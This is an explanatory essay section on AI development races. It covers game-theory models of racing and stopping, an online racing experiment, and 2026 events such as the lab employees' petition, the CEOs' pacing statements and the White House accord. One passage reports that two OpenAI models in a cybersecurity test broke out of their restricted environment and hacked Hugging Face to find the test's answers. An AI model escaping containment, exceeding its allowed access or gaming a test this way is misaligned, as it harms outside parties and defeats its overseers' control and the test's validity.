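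The promise must still be enforceable after a company wins, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company has to give up its profits while its rivals keep theirs. That condition is harder to meet with twenty contenders than with four, since any one of them could block the agreement by refusing.

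Competition could make first place less valuable even without any promise. If several labs reach AGI within months of each other and customers can easily switch between them, the first will earn less from its lead. In the same model, five companies with an enmity of 0.22 are about as safe as two with an enmity of 0.5. New contenders could therefore make development safer if they reduced the reward for winning by enough, although they would narrow the leader's margin in the meantime. They would make it less safe if the winner could still shut everyone else out.

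Falling profits give states less reason to slow down. Tan argues that a state which sees no limit to how much it could lose by coming second will rationally drop its safeguards to go faster. A government that fears conquest won't care much about AI companies' profits, so neither a windfall clause nor a price war would slow it much.

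## What experiments and attempts at restraint show about racing

Models of racing assume that developers respond to their rivals in particular ways. A small experiment and the leading labs' statements and actions in 2026 now provide some evidence about whether they do.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online to play companies in a technological race. Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

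Players also earned a few points each round. They got 1 each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If only one played Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. If the winner had played Unsafe, a "setback" could wipe out their earnings, a risk that losers did not face. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

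Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player can gain by taking a small risk against a careful opponent. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win by half a step and could expect about 99 points, despite a 10 percent risk of losing everything. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7 points.

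The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, whose average age was 28.5. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how that person played.

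The finding in the paper's title comes from patterns that the researchers looked for afterwards. The clearest is imitation. In one analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

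The evidence about falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by 34 percent in one version of the analysis and 27 percent in another, but only the first result was statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

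Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, always playing Unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it was to start Safe and then copy the opponent. But in the version that best fitted the experiment, success hardly affected which strategies spread, so that version gives little support to the idea that competition selects for recklessness.

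Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show whether people with a rival are less careful than people working alone. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt rivals and the public too. These two features limit the results more than the small stakes do, though people playing for £2 may behave differently from executives with billions at stake. Each race also had only two players, so the results can't show how adding more players would change behavior.

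Of these results, imitation is the most likely to apply to companies, which also watch each other closely. Participants imitated caution as well as risk-taking. They were more likely to play Safe after their opponent had, so a lab that visibly slowed down might encourage others to do the same.

### When everyone would rather stop

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading labs said they would welcome a general slowdown. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and use a model to explain why such an agreement is hard.

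In their model, two firms each improve their own AI and choose when to stop for good. A firm's profits rise as its own AI improves and fall as its rival's does. Development carries a risk of a disaster that would destroy both firms. This risk depends only on the more advanced system and disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. A firm that is level with its rival has a reason to continue only while further development raises its profits at a rate above the hazard rate of disaster. Past that point, either firm can stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too. Competition still takes them further than one firm would go alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm whose rival never got started would stop at a hazard rate of about 0.43 a year, while two evenly matched firms may continue until the rate reaches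 0.8.

When news of a stop arrives late, the firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime, so each firm would rather stop second. If news travels fast enough, both still stop, after an average extra delay of about the same order as the time the news takes to arrive. If it travels too slowly, both may race forever.

Another example in the paper shows how slowly news can travel before a firm is no longer willing to stop first. Suppose that development raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, a rival's progress lowers them at 25 percent a year, the interest rate is 10 percent, and disaster arrives after an average of one year of further development. Stopping together is then worth ten times a firm's current annual profit, and racing forever is worth about 1.2 times. Because the danger is so great, a firm that is sure its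 rival will follow should be willing to stop first as long as news of its decision takes less than 15 years on average to reach the rival.

Doubt about whether the rival would stop is harder to overcome. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be of a type that never stops. A firm that stops against such a rival gets only about 0.7 times its current annual profit. If news takes two years to arrive on average, and each firm thinks there is less than a 9 percent chance that the other would ever stop, neither stops and disaster is certain. Between 9 and 17 percent, they may both stop immediately or both race forever. Above 17 percent, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome, although some risk of it remains.

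Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can make firms less likely to stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the news takes three years to arrive, both may stop at the same time, because waiting to check on the other would be too dangerous. If it takes one year, each prefers to wait and check, so neither stops. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival would soon follow.

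The firms in this example need little trust because they face a very high risk. Under milder assumptions, the same formulas give a higher level of required trust. If development raised profits at 10 percent a year, a rival's progress lowered them at 5 percent, and the hazard rate of disaster were 0.15 a year, each firm would need to be about 26 percent sure of the other, even if news took only a month to arrive. And if development raises profits faster than it adds danger, a firm prefers to keep developing no matter what its rival does. Two executives can therefore both sincerely want a pause but disagree about whether it is time for one.

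The model also doesn't let a firm restart after it stops. A real lab could pause for three months and then resume, so it risks less by pausing first, but its pause is also less convincing to rivals. If firms see every stop immediately, the upper limit on how far they go holds for any number of firms. Once firms have doubts about their rivals, each additional rival is another that might never stop, as in a trust dilemma with many players.

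### Knowing how close a rival is

A lab can know that its rival is still racing without knowing how far the rival has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what happens when competitors learn about each other's ability. They extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which safety slows a team down, so that the better performer no longer always wins. If two states' performance levels are *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability

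*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup>/(*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>).

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead in performance is. A state ahead by 0.5 wins 62 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when *m* is 10.

Learning about a rival's abilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If two states discover that they are far apart, both can take more precautions, since the one behind is unlikely to catch up by skipping them. If they discover that they are close, each may drop its precautions to gain a small advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is so decisive that a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. Public knowledge of both states' abilities is therefore usually safer than each state knowing only its own, but it is more dangerous in highly decisive races.

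The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got with its own. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Better information might have prevented that race.

AI labs have recently begun to publish more about their progress, including loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies still disagree about how to measure progress and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026). Judging by the two models, it is more helpful to know whether a lab has slowed down than to know the exact ranking. An outside evaluator could in principle confirm that a lab had cut back its training without revealing that its rival was only two weeks behind.

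### From a petition to an accord

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

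The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of slowing down later. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman said OpenAI had also helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

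The petition followed an accident at OpenAI. During an internal cybersecurity test, two of the company's models broke out of their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI then shut down the more capable model, an unreleased research prototype. It also paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wrote in a blog post that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

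The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

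On September 12, the heads of the leading labs went further than the petition. Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must control the pace of frontier AI. Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all endorsed the essay or its main idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk's support was the most surprising, since he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Huamani and Chan, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the agreement followed a former researcher's warning.

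Amodei argued that if democracies slowed down by more than the American lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Epoch AI estimates that this lead has averaged seven months, so by his reasoning the United States could delay by about seven months in total, or less if the lead is smaller. Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of mind in China.

On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it and that its commitments to safety practices are voluntary. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the accord's title is less specific than it sounds. Gan objects that the accord sets no limit on speed.

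The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By early December, however, they had not announced a common limit on training or a shared rule for when to slow down. Labs kept releasing new models, and the top ranking kept changing hands.

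### The forecast of a joint limit

In May 2023, Metaculus asked whether three or more frontier labs would issue a joint statement before 2026 committing to constrain their AI's capabilities. The question, *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, resolved no. An early copy of it shows a combined forecast of 17.2 percent, and later copies show 10 percent, 2.8 percent and, shortly before it closed, 0.5 percent. The squared error was 0.03 for the early forecast and almost zero for the last.

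These scores are good but weak evidence of skill, because anyone who assumed that nothing unusual would happen would have scored even better. The forecasts about a lab acting alone are more informative. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) gave a 2.5 percent chance that any of the three would announce a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026, when the forecast for a joint statement was 10 percent. By late 2025, these forecasts were 0.1 and 0.5 percent. Forecasters therefore thought a joint promise was more likely than a pause by one lab. Pressure from rivals could explain the difference, but so could the fact that a pause demands more of a lab than a statement does.

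The events of 2026 would probably not have changed the answer even if they had come before the deadline. The petition asked for tools to slow development, and the chief executives agreed that pacing was necessary, but neither event committed three labs to a limit on what their AI could do.

### Rivals and other causes

The labs' behaviour fits the idea that rivals prevent them from slowing down. They asked for a common, verifiable system, and Nolan reports that experts think no company could credibly slow down alone without the risk of losing ground to less cautious rivals. A company that didn't care about safety would have had less reason to ask the government for the means to restrain it.

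But blaming rivals is also convenient for a company that wants to continue anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a firm whose rival never started keeps developing until the danger outweighs the extra profit. So the continued training of larger models doesn't show how much of labs' speed comes from competition.

Rivalry also doesn't explain the timing well, because the labs were already competing fiercely in January, when Hassabis and Amodei spoke at Davos. By September, OpenAI's models had broken into another company, prominent researchers had spoken out, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it didn't choose. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal.

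The government had also slowed some releases. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that expects such interventions may prefer a predictable rule for everyone, even if it isn't worried about catastrophe.

The evidence about investors is mixed. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If that was the real reason, OpenAI delayed raising money for the sake of safety and thought that public shareholders would make caution harder. Anthropic filed to go public the following month. Investors would press even a company with no close rival to grow.

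Companies' records on earlier promises give a reason to doubt the new ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. These findings are consistent with competition wearing down voluntary promises, but the same thing could also have happened if the promises had been easy to make and became hard to keep.

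David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their statements would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election-season ploy. Slowing down would show that companies can restrain themselves despite competition. A refusal would prove less than Sacks suggested, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might still refuse to go first.

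OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face break-in comes closest to passing. It shows that a leading lab can stop some of its work while its rivals continue, at least after an accident of its own. It isn't evidence that a lab would stop because of a warning alone, or for long enough to fall behind.
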